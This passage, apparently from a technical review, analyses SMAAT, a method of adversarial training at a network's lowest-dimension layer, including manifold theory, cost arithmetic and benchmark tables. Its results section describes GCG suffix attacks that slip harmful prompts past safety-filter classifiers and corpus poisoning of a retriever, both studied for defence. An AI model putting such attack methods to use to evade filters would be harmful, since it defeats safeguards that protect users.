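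They also used three existing datasets: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (faces). To approximate the manifolds, they trained a separate generative network for each class. Each network encodes an image as ten numbers and decodes those numbers back into an image.

They then attacked ordinary classifiers with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. On FONTS, the nearest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST, where they replaced the manifold with a flat space through 50 neighbouring images.

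Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is close to zero everywhere on the manifold after successful training. Moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss, so its gradient has to point away from the manifold. But the number of off-manifold directions is again enough to explain the result. In 784 dimensions, the component of a random perturbation perpendicular to a six-dimensional sheet is 99.6% as long as the whole perturbation, and for a 50-dimensional sheet it is 97% as long.

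### On-manifold examples as generalisation errors

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues perturbed the numbers that describe an image instead of its pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \ell\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

Here z is the image's code, dec is the decoder that turns a code into an image, and η limits the change ζ in each number of the code. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. An image counts only if its original label y is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Using a separate decoder for each class is meant to ensure this.

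An on-manifold adversarial example is therefore an image that could have appeared in the test set and that the network misclassifies, so Stutz and colleagues call such examples generalisation errors. To test this idea, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As this number grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The link was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

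They conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", which is too strong. Test error is an average over the data, whereas an attack searches for the worst point near each image. On Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres dataset, for example, a network with no measurable test error still had on-manifold errors close to almost every point. Training on such errors could make a network much harder to attack on the manifold without visibly improving its test accuracy.

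### What each kind of training did to the errors

Stutz and colleagues next trained classifiers on equal numbers of unaltered and adversarial images, and reported the errors mostly as curves. On FONTS, on-manifold training lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images, but it did not improve robustness to ordinary attacks. The reduction in test error was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST. It returned when they dropped the generative network and instead searched for adversarial images among shifts, rotations and similar changes known not to alter an image's class.

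In another test, which used a single generative network for all the classes, on-manifold training slightly raised the test error because some of the perturbed images had turned into a different letter or digit. To improve accuracy, the examples must be correctly labeled as well as on the manifold.

Ordinary adversarial training protected the networks against ordinary attacks but raised the test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. With 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, it matched the accuracy of normal training. At least on FONTS, then, off-manifold examples made the task harder to learn, because the network had to handle noise-like patterns as well as letters, but they did not limit the accuracy it could reach with enough data. Stutz and colleagues suggest that on EMNIST, an easier task, the same patterns may even have prevented overfitting.

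### Training on both kinds at once

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built an image dataset whose manifold is known exactly. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They then replaced each of these photographs, and 7,200 test photographs, with the most similar image the generator could produce. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, therefore lies on the generator's manifold.

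Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, whose photographs lie near the manifold of a generative model but not exactly on it. Both groups trained one network normally, one on ordinary PGD examples, one on PGD examples found through the generator, and one on both kinds. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

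| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Ordinary PGD | On-manifold PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Normal | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | Ordinary adversarial | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| | On-manifold adversarial | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| | Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| | Ordinary adversarial | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| | On-manifold adversarial | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
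| | Both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

The results on On-Manifold ImageNet match the premise that off-manifold examples teach robustness and on-manifold examples teach accuracy. On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points but gave the network no defence against ordinary PGD. Ordinary adversarial training gave 38.9% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

On CIFAR-10, only half of the premise holds. On-manifold training lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points, slightly more than ordinary adversarial training did. The likely reason is that the generated images differ from real photographs, so the network learned from pictures unlike those in the test. On-Manifold ImageNet removes this difficulty because its training and test images both come from the generator. (The ImageNet figures that Xiao and colleagues report match those of Lin and colleagues in all but one cell,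 so they are not a second confirmation.)

Stronger on-manifold attacks did not improve accuracy either. When Lin and colleagues generated the examples with one attack step instead of five, clean accuracy was higher, at 80.8%. They also tested the networks on the original photographs, which lie off the generator's manifold. The normally trained network scored 67.2%, the one with ordinary adversarial training 71.1%, and the one with five-step on-manifold training 73.9%. Ordinary, off-manifold adversarial training thus raised clean accuracy on these photographs, probably because it prepared the network for the small differences between a photograph and its generated copy.

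Whether on-manifold training gives robustness depends on the attack. Against an attack that adds fog to the generated images, on-manifold training gave 22.4% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training gave 19.8%. Against one that stretches the image like rubber, on-manifold training gave 48.7%, ordinary adversarial training 50.3%, and normal training 1.2%. The premise that off-manifold examples teach robustness and on-manifold examples teach accuracy therefore holds only if "robustness" means resistance to small changes in many pixels. Replacing words in a text with near-synonyms produces another readable sentence, so that attack may be more like fog or stretching than pixel noise.

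The results for networks trained on both kinds of example are the most relevant to SMAAT, which tries to raise the proportion of off-manifold examples. Joint training cut that proportion from nearly all to about half, yet robust accuracy under ordinary PGD fell by only 1.0 point on On-Manifold ImageNet and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The number of off-manifold examples had not changed, because each image still came with an ordinary adversarial example. Robustness seems to depend on having enough off-manifold examples, and their proportion seems to make little difference. If that is also true in inner layers, perturbing a layer where the proportion is slightly higher should achieve little.

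### Why ordinary adversarial training neglects the manifold

Like Altinisik and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues defined the manifold by the data's main linear directions. On CIFAR-10, an attack confined to the 500 directions with the most variance reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 12%, while one confined to the 500 with the least variance reduced it to 22%. With the same number of directions, the on-manifold attack did more damage. This supports the view that most adversarial examples are off-manifold because there are more directions off the manifold than along it.

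They report the same pattern for an adversarially trained network, concluding that on-manifold attacks remain stronger. But with 1,000 directions, they give accuracy as 58.7% under the off-manifold attack and 66.4% under the on-manifold attack, which would make the off-manifold attack stronger.

Their theory deals with two normally distributed classes that have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same variance λᵢ along each main direction i. The best classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, so it relies heavily on directions in which the classes differ and the data vary little. Xiao and colleagues worked out how ordinary adversarial training changes the variances that the model learns:

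$$\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{adv}}}{\lambda_i}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}}$$

L is a positive number that shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. For L = 1, the model overestimates a variance of 10 by a factor of 1.19 and a variance of 0.1 by a factor of 13.7, and it divides the corresponding weights by the same factors. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier almost stop using the low-variance, off-manifold directions and barely changes its use of the others. This reduces accuracy only if the low-variance directions contain information about the class.

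In the same model, training through a generator multiplies all the variances along a flat manifold by one common factor. This changes no classifications, so on-manifold training does not improve accuracy. But the model assumes unlimited training data, so the classifier has already learned the true distribution and has no generalisation errors left to correct. This fits the finding on FONTS that on-manifold training helps most when there are few training images. A weakness of the theory is that its loss measures how improbable an input is under the model, not whether the classifier gets it wrong.

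### Images lose accuracy and encoders do not

Altinisik and colleagues use the premise to explain why adversarial training affects encoder language models differently from image classifiers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) described this contrast earlier in *FreeLB*. They cite figures showing that adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, while language models often become more accurate.

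The FreeLB method perturbs a text's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words at the model's input. Like the method of Shafahi and colleagues, it computes the gradients for the attack and for the weights in the same backward passes. But it averages the weight gradients over several PGD steps and updates the weights only once, after the last step. The model therefore learns from every perturbed version of the text, while ordinary PGD training takes about as much computation but uses only the last version.

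On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are small and don't always appear. In tests by Altinisik and colleagues, a later version, FreeLB++, raised clean accuracy on AG News and IMDB but lowered it on Yelp reviews, by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.9 for RoBERTa.

The same group, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, had already compared adversarial training methods for language models in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They found that perturbing embeddings significantly improved generalisation, while changing the input text, either during training or by adding altered texts to the data beforehand, gave better robustness.

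This result fits poorly with the manifold explanation. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so it seems more likely to be off-manifold than a text with a replaced word, which is still a text. Yet perturbing embeddings improved accuracy, and replacing words improved robustness. The explanation could still be right if replacing a word produces a sentence nobody would write, or if a point between two real embeddings counts as on-manifold because the measure is linear. It therefore makes no firm prediction until someone measures whether each kind of example is on or off the manifold.

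### Other explanations for the contrast

Text consists of separate words, which could by itself explain why encoders gain less robustness. An image classifier is trained and tested on small pixel changes, whereas a language model trained with FreeLB on slight shifts in its embeddings is tested against an attacker who replaces a few words. Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations strictly stronger than changes to the text because they can reach points that no text can, but this is true only if the budget is large enough to reach the replacement word's embedding. With a smaller budget, the model never trains on anything like the attack, whatever the intrinsic dimension of its first layer.

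The budgets may also differ in effect. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues let every pixel value change by 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. FreeLB limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation across all of a text's embeddings. We can't tell from these limits which perturbation is larger relative to the distance between classes. If the embedding budgets are effectively smaller, encoders should lose less accuracy and gain less robustness, which is the observed pattern. Stutz and colleagues saw a similar trade-off among image classifiers alone, which became more accurate and less robust when the attack was weakened by stopping it at the first misclassification. A fair comparison would vary the budget in both kinds of model and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

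BERT also differs in that it has learned from a large body of text before it sees the task, while CIFAR-10 classifiers usually start from random weights. Adversarial training needs more data to reach the same accuracy, and pretraining may supply some of it. Pretraining does not provide robustness by itself. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) points out that models like BERT can still fail badly when an attacker replaces a few words. Pretraining does not seem to be essential for the gain in accuracy either, because Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adversarial training helped simpler language models and machine translation.

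Small perturbations of the embeddings may also act as regularisation. A large model can overfit a few thousand labelled sentences, and perturbing the embeddings stops it from relying on their exact values. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained with FreeLB were less sensitive to changes in the embeddings and also generalised better. If regularisation explains the gains, small datasets should benefit most, but the results for BERT are mixed. The score rose from 52.1 to 54.5 on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples and only from 93.5 to 93.6 on a sentiment task with 67,000. On a paraphrase task with 3,700 examples, however, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

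These explanations are compatible with one another and with an effect of intrinsic dimension. Decoders could help to separate them. Like encoders, decoders are pretrained on text, but Altinisik and colleagues report that they have a low normalised intrinsic dimension in the first layer. One could train an encoder and a decoder of similar size to classify the same texts, perturbing the embeddings of each model with a budget scaled to the distances between its embeddings. If dimension causes the contrast, the decoder should behave like an image classifier, gaining more robustness and losing clean accuracy. If the cause is discrete text, small budgets, pretraining or regularisation, the two models should respond similarly.

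## How does adversarial training at the layer of lowest dimension work?

SMAAT keeps the min-max problem and the PGD search of ordinary adversarial training but moves the search to a different layer. It has four steps:

1. Run the training data through an already trained network and use TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's representations.
2. Select the layer with the lowest estimate, called l*.
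3. For each training example, run PGD on the representation in that layer to find a damaging perturbation.
4. Update the weights of the layers after it, so that the network answers correctly despite the perturbation.

Altinisik and colleagues carry out the first two steps once per model and task, and describe the added computation as marginal. This is plausible, because recording the representations takes one forward pass per example, which is less computation than one epoch of training (one full pass through the training data).

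### From a condition to a choice of layer

Altinisik and colleagues start from the usual min-max problem and add the condition that the perturbed input must be off-manifold. They then relax this condition so that the input only has to be off-manifold in at least one layer. Enforcing even the relaxed condition would require a model of the manifold. They consider generative networks too computationally demanding for modeling it and linear directions too simple, although they use linear directions for their own measurements.

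They therefore drop the condition and perturb the layer where they expect PGD to satisfy it most often. If f₁ stands for the layers up to l* and f₂ for the layers after it, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{l^*}}\ \ell\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

This objective does not require the perturbation to leave the manifold. PGD perturbs in whichever direction raises the loss most, and if that direction lies along the manifold, the resulting example is on-manifold. The method therefore relies entirely on the premise that low intrinsic dimension makes off-manifold examples more common.

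The budget ε has the subscript l* because the scale of the representations differs from layer to layer. The objective doesn't specify a norm, which matters a great deal in a wide layer. At BERT's width of 768, a budget of 0.1 per coordinate allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 2.8, about 28 times what a Euclidean budget of 0.1 allows.

### The selection rule

If I_l is the estimated intrinsic dimension of layer l, the rule for a network of n layers is

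$$l^*=\max\{\,l\in[1,n]\;:\; I_l\le I_i\ \text{ for every } i<l\,\}$$

The rule selects the layer with the lowest estimated intrinsic dimension, or the deepest such layer if there is a tie. For example, if the estimates for five layers are 20, 14, 17, 14 and 16, layers 2 and 4 tie, and the rule selects layer 4. Altinisik and colleagues prefer the deepest layer because the attack then has fewer layers to pass through.

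This preference matters only when layers tie exactly for the lowest estimate. If layer 4 had an estimate of 14.1 instead of 14, the rule would select layer 2, even though the random error of TwoNN is about 0.14 for 10,000 points at this dimension. A rule that accepted any layer within the margin of error of the lowest estimate would serve the stated purpose better.

### Raw or normalised dimension

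Altinisik and colleagues wrote the rule with the raw intrinsic dimension, m, but their evidence and their argument about off-manifold examples use the normalised dimension, m/d. Where the width shrinks towards the output, this can change the selected layer, as in this made-up example:

| Layer | Width (d) | Intrinsic dimension (m) | m/d | Off-manifold share of a random perturbation (1 − m/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
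| 1 | 4,096 | 30 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 24 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 256 | 12 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

Layer 3 has the lowest raw dimension, but layer 1 has the lowest normalised dimension. The rule as written selects layer 1, which is the worst of the three layers for the rule's purpose because random perturbations are most off-manifold there, though the differences are small.

The same conflict could arise in VGG-13. Altinisik and colleagues state that the first layer of image models always has the lowest intrinsic dimension, but this is reliable only for m/d. In such networks, m usually rises and then falls, and if it ends below its starting value, the rule as written selects a late layer.

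A rule based on raw dimension would also nearly always select the output of a two-class classifier if the output counted as a layer, because the output is only two numbers and its intrinsic dimension can't exceed 2. Normalised dimension, m/d, avoids this because it is 50% or 100% for two numbers that vary in one or two dimensions. Neither measure works for BERT's class marker before the first layer, where the marker's dimension is zero, so the comparison has to start after that point.

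### Training BERT and RoBERTa

In BERT and RoBERTa, both measures select the last layer. Altinisik and colleagues perturb the class marker's final representation just before it enters the classification head, the small layer that turns it into a score for each class. They start from models already fine-tuned on the task, freeze everything before the head, and train the head for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, using five PGD steps per update.

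The perturbation budget varies widely between tasks. For BERT it is 0.1 on Yelp and AG News and 0.8 on the IMDB film reviews. For RoBERTa it is 0.1 on Yelp, 0.6 on AG News and 0.03 on IMDB, so IMDB has the largest budget for BERT and the smallest for RoBERTa. Intrinsic dimension determines which layer to perturb but does not determine how far, so developers have to find the budget by trial.

The objective minimises over all the network's weights, but this procedure trains only the head. For BERT-base with two classes, the head has 1,538 of the model's more than 100 million parameters. Freezing the rest keeps the representations fixed, so the estimates of their dimension remain valid throughout training. It also prevents training from weakening the perturbations simply by enlarging the representations. If the layers below could multiply every representation by ten, a perturbation of length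 0.1 would have only a tenth of its previous effect, but the network would be no more resistant to changed words.

### The worst perturbation of a linear head

We can compute the inner maximum exactly when the head is linear. Let h be the fixed representation of a text, and let y be its class label, either +1 or −1. The head computes the score w·h + b, where w is its weight vector and b is a constant, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))).

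A perturbation δ changes y times the score by y(w·δ). Under the Euclidean norm, a vector of length at most ε lowers this quantity most by pointing directly against yw:

$$\delta=-\,\epsilon\,y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The change is then −ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot h+b)+\epsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The score is 5. Since w has length 5, the worst perturbation for ε = 0.1 is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the score to 4.5 and raises the loss from 0.0067 to 0.0110.

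This formula makes PGD unnecessary for a two-class head, because the loss gradient with respect to h always lies along w, so one step of length ε reaches the maximum. If ε limits each coordinate separately, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖ in the formula. With four classes, as in AG News, no formula this simple exists, but the worst Euclidean perturbation still lies in the three-dimensional space spanned by the differences between the classes' weight vectors. If the trained part contains a hidden layer, as it does in some versions of these classifiers, the derivation applies only to the last layer of that part.

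The intrinsic dimension of the data does not appear in this loss. Every perturbation of every text lies along the same line, whether the representations have 10 dimensions or 400. How far a perturbation goes off the manifold depends on the direction of w. If w runs mainly from one class's cluster to the other's, the perturbations are largely on-manifold, as measured by projection error.

### What training the head can change

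Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the distance from h to the decision boundary. If s is this distance, counted as negative for a text on the wrong side, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-\|w\|\,(s-\epsilon))\big)$$

Adversarial training of the head is therefore ordinary training with every text moved ε closer to the boundary. It can rotate the boundary by changing the direction of w, shift it by changing b, or alter the head's confidence by changing the length of w, but the features the head relies on stay the same.

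If some boundary leaves every training text more than ε away on the correct side, the loss can approach zero as ‖w‖ grows. The texts nearest the boundary then dominate the loss, so training favours the boundary whose nearest text is farthest away. Ordinary training of the head favours the same boundary, because subtracting ε from every distance doesn't change which one is best. The value of ε affects the final boundary only if some texts lie closer to it than ε or training stops early. To isolate the effect of the perturbations, one would retrain the head with ε set to zero, keeping the frozen features, learning rate and number of epochs the same.

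During training, however, the budget does have an effect that fits the manifold account. One update on a single text changes the weights by

$$\eta\,q\left(y\,h-\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and q is the probability that the head gives to the wrong class under the worst perturbation. In ordinary training the second term is missing. If the representations lie in a flat subspace, ordinary training never changes the part of w perpendicular to it, as in the derivation of leftover weights. The second term shrinks that part at every update. With η = 0.1, ε = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 1 and an average q of 0.05, again chosen for illustration, the leftover weights fall below 1% of their initial length after 10,000 updates.

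Perturbing the last layer can therefore remove an off-manifold weakness of the head. Weight decay does the same without an attack, but it stays at full strength as q becomes small, whereas the adversarial term weakens.

A better boundary in this layer may not stop an attacker who changes words. The Euclidean budget treats all directions alike, but replacing words may move the representation much farther in some directions than in others. Suppose the two classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an attacker can lower the first coordinate by 3 but can't change the second. Weighting both coordinates equally gives the largest Euclidean margin, but the attack can then move a text from (1, 1) to (−2, 1), across the boundary. A head that used only the second coordinate would resist this attack, but the training objective doesn't favor such a head. And if an attack moves a text's representation to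 the middle of the other class's cluster, no flat boundary can correct the error without misclassifying ordinary texts.

Making w longer doesn't change which texts the head classifies correctly, but it could affect a test of robustness. Attacks such as TextFooler look for important words by removing each in turn and measuring how much the predicted probability falls. In single-precision arithmetic, a two-class score above about 17 gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1. If training raised scores this high, many of these removals would leave the probability unchanged, and the attack might target the wrong words even though the boundary had not moved. A test could rule this out by giving the attacker the raw scores.

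### Image models and decoders

For image models and decoders, Altinisik and colleagues select the first layer, so SMAAT is the same as ordinary adversarial training and saves no computation. For these models, their work adds only an explanation of why the ordinary method suits them.

Estimating the dimension only once is also harder to justify here. With the perturbation at the first layer, nearly all the weights change during training, which may change the dimensions of the later layers. A layer that starts with a higher dimension could later have the lowest.

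In all eight models measured, the layer of lowest dimension was either the first or the last. The measurements therefore did not cover networks where that layer is in the middle, which is where a dimension estimate would be most useful. For the architectures studied, a developer could follow the advice without estimating dimension, by perturbing the last layer of an encoder and the first layer of the others.

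### The cost of the search

Full-depth adversarial training with P attack steps takes about P + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. If only a fraction u of the network's computation lies above the perturbed layer, each attack step takes about u times as much as a full-depth one, so the cost relative to full-depth adversarial training is

$$\frac{1+Pu}{P+1}$$

At the last layer of BERT, u is almost zero, because the head is tiny compared with the twelve transformer layers below it. An almost free attack leaves a cost of 1/(P + 1):

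| Attack steps (P) | Cost when perturbing halfway up (u = 1/2) | Cost when perturbing the last layer (u ≈ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 58% | 17% |
| 10 | 55% | 9% |

Altinisik and colleagues describe the saving inconsistently. In one place they say it is proportional to P(n − l*), which would make it zero for the last layer, where it is greatest. In their detailed analysis, they correctly say that it grows with l*.

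The table assumes that the encoder still trains along with the head. Freezing the encoder saves more computation, because the update then needs no backward pass through it, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one. If the developer also turns off dropout, which randomly drops units during training, each text has the same representation in every epoch. The developer can then compute the representations once, store them, and train the head for all ten epochs with almost no further computation. Ordinary training of the head alone would benefit just as much from freezing the encoder.

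### Two claims about GPU time

Altinisik and colleagues reported different GPU savings for SMAAT in the 2024 and published versions of their paper. In 2024, they wrote that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. In the abstract published in 2025, they described it as "cutting GPU time by 25–33%", which would mean it still needs 67–75%.

The earlier claim matches 1/(P + 1) for two or three attack steps. It also agrees with other statements in the 2024 version that SMAAT trains about three times as fast as standard adversarial training and about as fast as ordinary training. But the classifiers used five steps, for which the same calculation gives 17%, or less with a frozen encoder. The comparison may have used fewer steps, or the measured times may have included work common to both methods, such as loading data.

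With two to five attack steps, the 2025 claim would hold only if the perturbation entered about 30% to 50% of the way up the network, but SMAAT perturbs encoders at the very end. With three attack steps, a method that needed 67–75% of the time of standard adversarial training would take about three times as long as ordinary training. Yet Altinisik and colleagues describe SMAAT as having "no training overhead" in their conference slides and as needing "just a fraction of the GPU time" in a summary for lay readers. The change in the abstract is therefore more likely a slip in wording than a new measurement, and for encoders a reduction to 25–33% is more credible.

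## Did training at that layer make models more robust?

Altinisik and colleagues tested SMAAT on encoders that classified texts, screened prompts for harmful requests, or retrieved passages for a question-answering model. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the 2024 version of their paper. The 2025 version adds tests on text generation.

### Classifying texts when an attacker can replace words

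For text classification, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, then attacked the models using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. An attack could replace up to 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a review, with at most 50 candidates per word. Of the three attacks, PWWS uses synonyms as candidates, TextFooler uses words with similar embeddings, and BERT-Attack uses words that a language model predicts would fit.

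They compared SMAAT with ordinary fine-tuning and six defences. ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of each word's synonyms, and FreeLB++ perturbs the word embeddings at the first layer. SAFER classifies many copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms and combines the predictions. TMD uses a generative network to move the last layer's representation back towards the data manifold. RSMI masks important words and adds random noise in every layer.

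The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks. The "best rival" is the defence other than SMAAT with the highest average.

| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, SMAAT | Robust, ordinary | Robust, FreeLB++ | Robust, best rival | Robust, SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 47.1 | 58.4 (TMD) | 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 32.6 | 38.9 (TMD) | 67.4 |
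| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 | 97.0 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 36.1 (DNE) | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7 | 94.6 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 59.7 (TMD) | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 | 93.5 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 59.6 (TMD) | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 | 98.0 | 15.7 | 39.9 | 63.6 (TMD) | 82.6 |

SMAAT beats the best rival by 13 to 40 points, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The largest drop, 0.5 points, amounts to five texts.

Altinisik and colleagues report smaller leads of 8.6, 15.7 and 28.8 points for BERT and 6.0, 5.8 and 19.0 for RoBERTa. Most of these don't match the table because they compare SMAAT with the average of the best scores that any rival reached against each attack, which is stricter than comparing it with any single rival. For BERT on AG News, the best rival scores are 76.1% against PWWS and 63.2% against TextFooler, both by RSMI, and 55.2% against BERT-Attack, by TMD. They average 64.8%, 8.6 points below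 SMAAT. The same calculation gives the other five figures to within 0.1 points.

RSMI has no three-attack average because testing it with BERT-Attack would have taken about 2,000 times as long as with TextFooler. On the other two attacks, SMAAT leads RSMI by 28.7 points for BERT on Yelp, 18.5 for RoBERTa on Yelp and 13.2 for BERT on IMDB. In the remaining three cases they differ by about three points or less, and RSMI is ahead for RoBERTa on AG News. With 1,000 texts, differences this small could be due to chance.

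FreeLB++ had the highest clean accuracy in four of the six cases. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to first-layer perturbations being mostly on-manifold. But the comparison with SMAAT doesn't isolate the effect of the layer choice, because FreeLB++ trains the whole model while SMAAT trains only the classification head.

### Filtering harmful prompts

A safety filter is a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe before they reach a chatbot. Altinisik and colleagues tried to get harmful prompts past such filters using Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which they set to add a string of 20 tokens to the end of each prompt. They searched for a new string for each combination of prompt and filter, with 50 rounds of 100 trials each. Robust accuracy in this test is the percentage of attacked harmful prompts that the filter still labels as harmful.

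The AdvBench dataset has 640 training prompts and 240 test prompts, half of them harmful. The other dataset, HH-RLHF, comes from human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and has about 88,000 training prompts and 4,600 test prompts. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset | Filter | Robust, ordinary | Robust, FreeLB++ | Robust, SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | BERT | 0 | 0 | 100 |
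| | RoBERTa | 0 | 0 | 99.2 |
| | DistilBERT | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| HH-RLHF | BERT | 26.4 | 48.5 | 51.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.3 | 34.0 | 96.8 |
| | DistilBERT | 6.5 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

According to the paper's introduction, SMAAT identifies 97–100% of attacked prompts, but this is true only on AdvBench. On HH-RLHF, SMAAT beat FreeLB++ by 62.8 points with RoBERTa but by only 3.1 with BERT and 5.4 with DistilBERT. The BERT filter still missed about half of the attacked prompts. Intrinsic dimension doesn't readily explain why the margin was so much larger with RoBERTa than with BERT, because it falls with depth in both models.

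GCG is used only to make harmful prompts look safe, so a filter can resist it by labelling more prompts as harmful, but it would then also block more safe prompts. On AdvBench this didn't happen with BERT or RoBERTa, which classified every unaltered test prompt correctly after SMAAT training. On HH-RLHF, RoBERTa's clean accuracy stayed at 94.8%, but this figure combines missed harmful prompts with blocked safe ones. Reporting the two errors separately would show whether the filter had become more likely to label prompts as harmful.

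### Retrieving passages from a poisoned collection

Contriever is a retriever, a model that represents questions and passages as vectors and returns the passages most similar to a question. Altinisik and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. In a corpus poisoning attack, the attacker adds passages written to be retrieved for many questions. Robust recall is the percentage of questions for which none of these passages appears among the top 10 or top 100 results.

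| Measure | Ordinary | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall, top 10 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Clean recall, top 100 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| Robust recall, 10 adversarial passages, top 10 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 99.5 |
| Robust recall, 10 adversarial passages, top 100 | 22.2 | 60.7 | 97.1 |
| Robust recall, 50 adversarial passages, top 10 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 85.7 |
| Robust recall, 50 adversarial passages, top 100 | 7.2 | 32.2 | 73.5 |

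SMAAT kept far more adversarial passages out of the results than FreeLB++ did, but lost 1.5 points of clean recall in the top 10. Robust recall measures only whether the retriever avoids the attacker's passages, not whether it still returns the right ones during an attack.

The retriever was tested only against poisoned passages. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that current adversarial training for language models often fails to generalise from one attack to another, and that combining complementary training methods can give strong robustness. SMAAT's retriever results may therefore not carry over to other attacks.

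It is also unclear how this result relates to the theory. Contriever isn't among the eight models whose intrinsic dimension Altinisik and colleagues show layer by layer. It has no classification head, and they don't specify which of its weights they trained.

### Adversarial texts prepared in advance

In the tests so far, the attacker searched for weaknesses in the model being tested. AdvGLUE instead tests every model on the same adversarial texts, which come from 17 types of attack and include some written by people. Altinisik and colleagues used four of its tasks, covering sentiment, duplicate questions and logical inference, along with the unaltered versions from GLUE. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

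| Model | Texts | Ordinary | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GLUE | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| | AdvGLUE | 39.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| RoBERTa | GLUE | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| | AdvGLUE | 27.5 | 37.1 | 39.6 |

On AdvGLUE, SMAAT raised accuracy over ordinary training by 5.6 points for BERT and 12.1 for RoBERTa, and beat FreeLB++ by about 2.5 points. Its gains over ordinary training were much larger under the word-replacement attacks, at 39 to 69 points. The tasks differ, and AdvGLUE's wider range of attacks may be harder to resist. The gains could also be smaller because AdvGLUE's texts are fixed, not found by searching the model being tested. If SMAAT made weaknesses harder to find without removing many of them, it would help less on fixed texts.

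The lead over FreeLB++ may also be slightly inflated. Altinisik and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and perturbation budgets for SMAAT but don't state which data they used to choose the final settings. If they chose the settings that scored best on the evaluation texts, some of the 2.5-point lead would come from that selection.

### Perturbing one layer after another

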